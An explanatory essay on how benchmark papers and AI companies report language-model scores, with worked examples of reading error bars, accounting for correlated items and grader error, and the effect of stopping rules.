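Most benchmark papers give readers little to check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results, and 17.1 per cent drew even some of their items at random, which weakens most claims about accuracy beyond the items tested. The review is somewhat dated and leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. More recently, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found systematic gaps in reporting across 101,843 results for 5,816 models.

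*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers the number of items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and any comparison of an automatic grader with people or other graders. These details are worth reporting for any benchmark, but the summary checklist omits which accuracy the score estimates, whether the items are related and when the evaluator decided to stop.

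A reader can often work out what an unlabelled error bar shows by calculating the standard error. Suppose a company publishes a score of 80 per cent on 500 items, with an unlabelled bar of ±1.8 points. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, so the bar probably shows one standard error either side of the score. That range covers the true value only about 68 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent margin is ±3.5 points. Arawjo found that AI companies usually plot one standard error, often without a clear label. The exception was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which plotted labelled 95 per cent intervals.

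If the bar were ±0.8 points, its width would match that of 2,500 independent grades, which suggests that the company ran each item five times and counted every response as a new item. A bar can also be narrow because it covers only the variation among responses to the same item. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic that describes "bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this keeps the problems fixed, so the bar would apply to accuracy on the benchmark and not on new problems. The reader therefore needs to know which of these accuracies the bar is for and how many responses were collected per item.

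The margin also depends on how many groups the items come from. If the 500 items come from 125 passages, with a correlation of 0.2 within each passage, the margin grows from 3.5 to 4.4 points. Real test sets can have far fewer groups for their size. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a medical triage test set with 17,942 rows that a program built from nine distinct sentences, and the project's own acceptance check returns no verdict on it.

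The reader also needs to know how often the grader is wrong. With q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.90, a raw score of 80 per cent corresponds to a true accuracy of 82.4 per cent. The margin is 4.9 points instead of the published 1.8 even if the company knows those rates exactly, and it is wider still if the company estimated them from a few hundred labels.

The reader can't tell from the score how the company decided when to stop testing. If the company chose 500 items in advance and ran the test once, the calculation is valid. If it stopped when the result looked good, or published the best of several attempts, the score is probably too high, and the reader can't correct it without knowing when the company checked the results and how many attempts it made.
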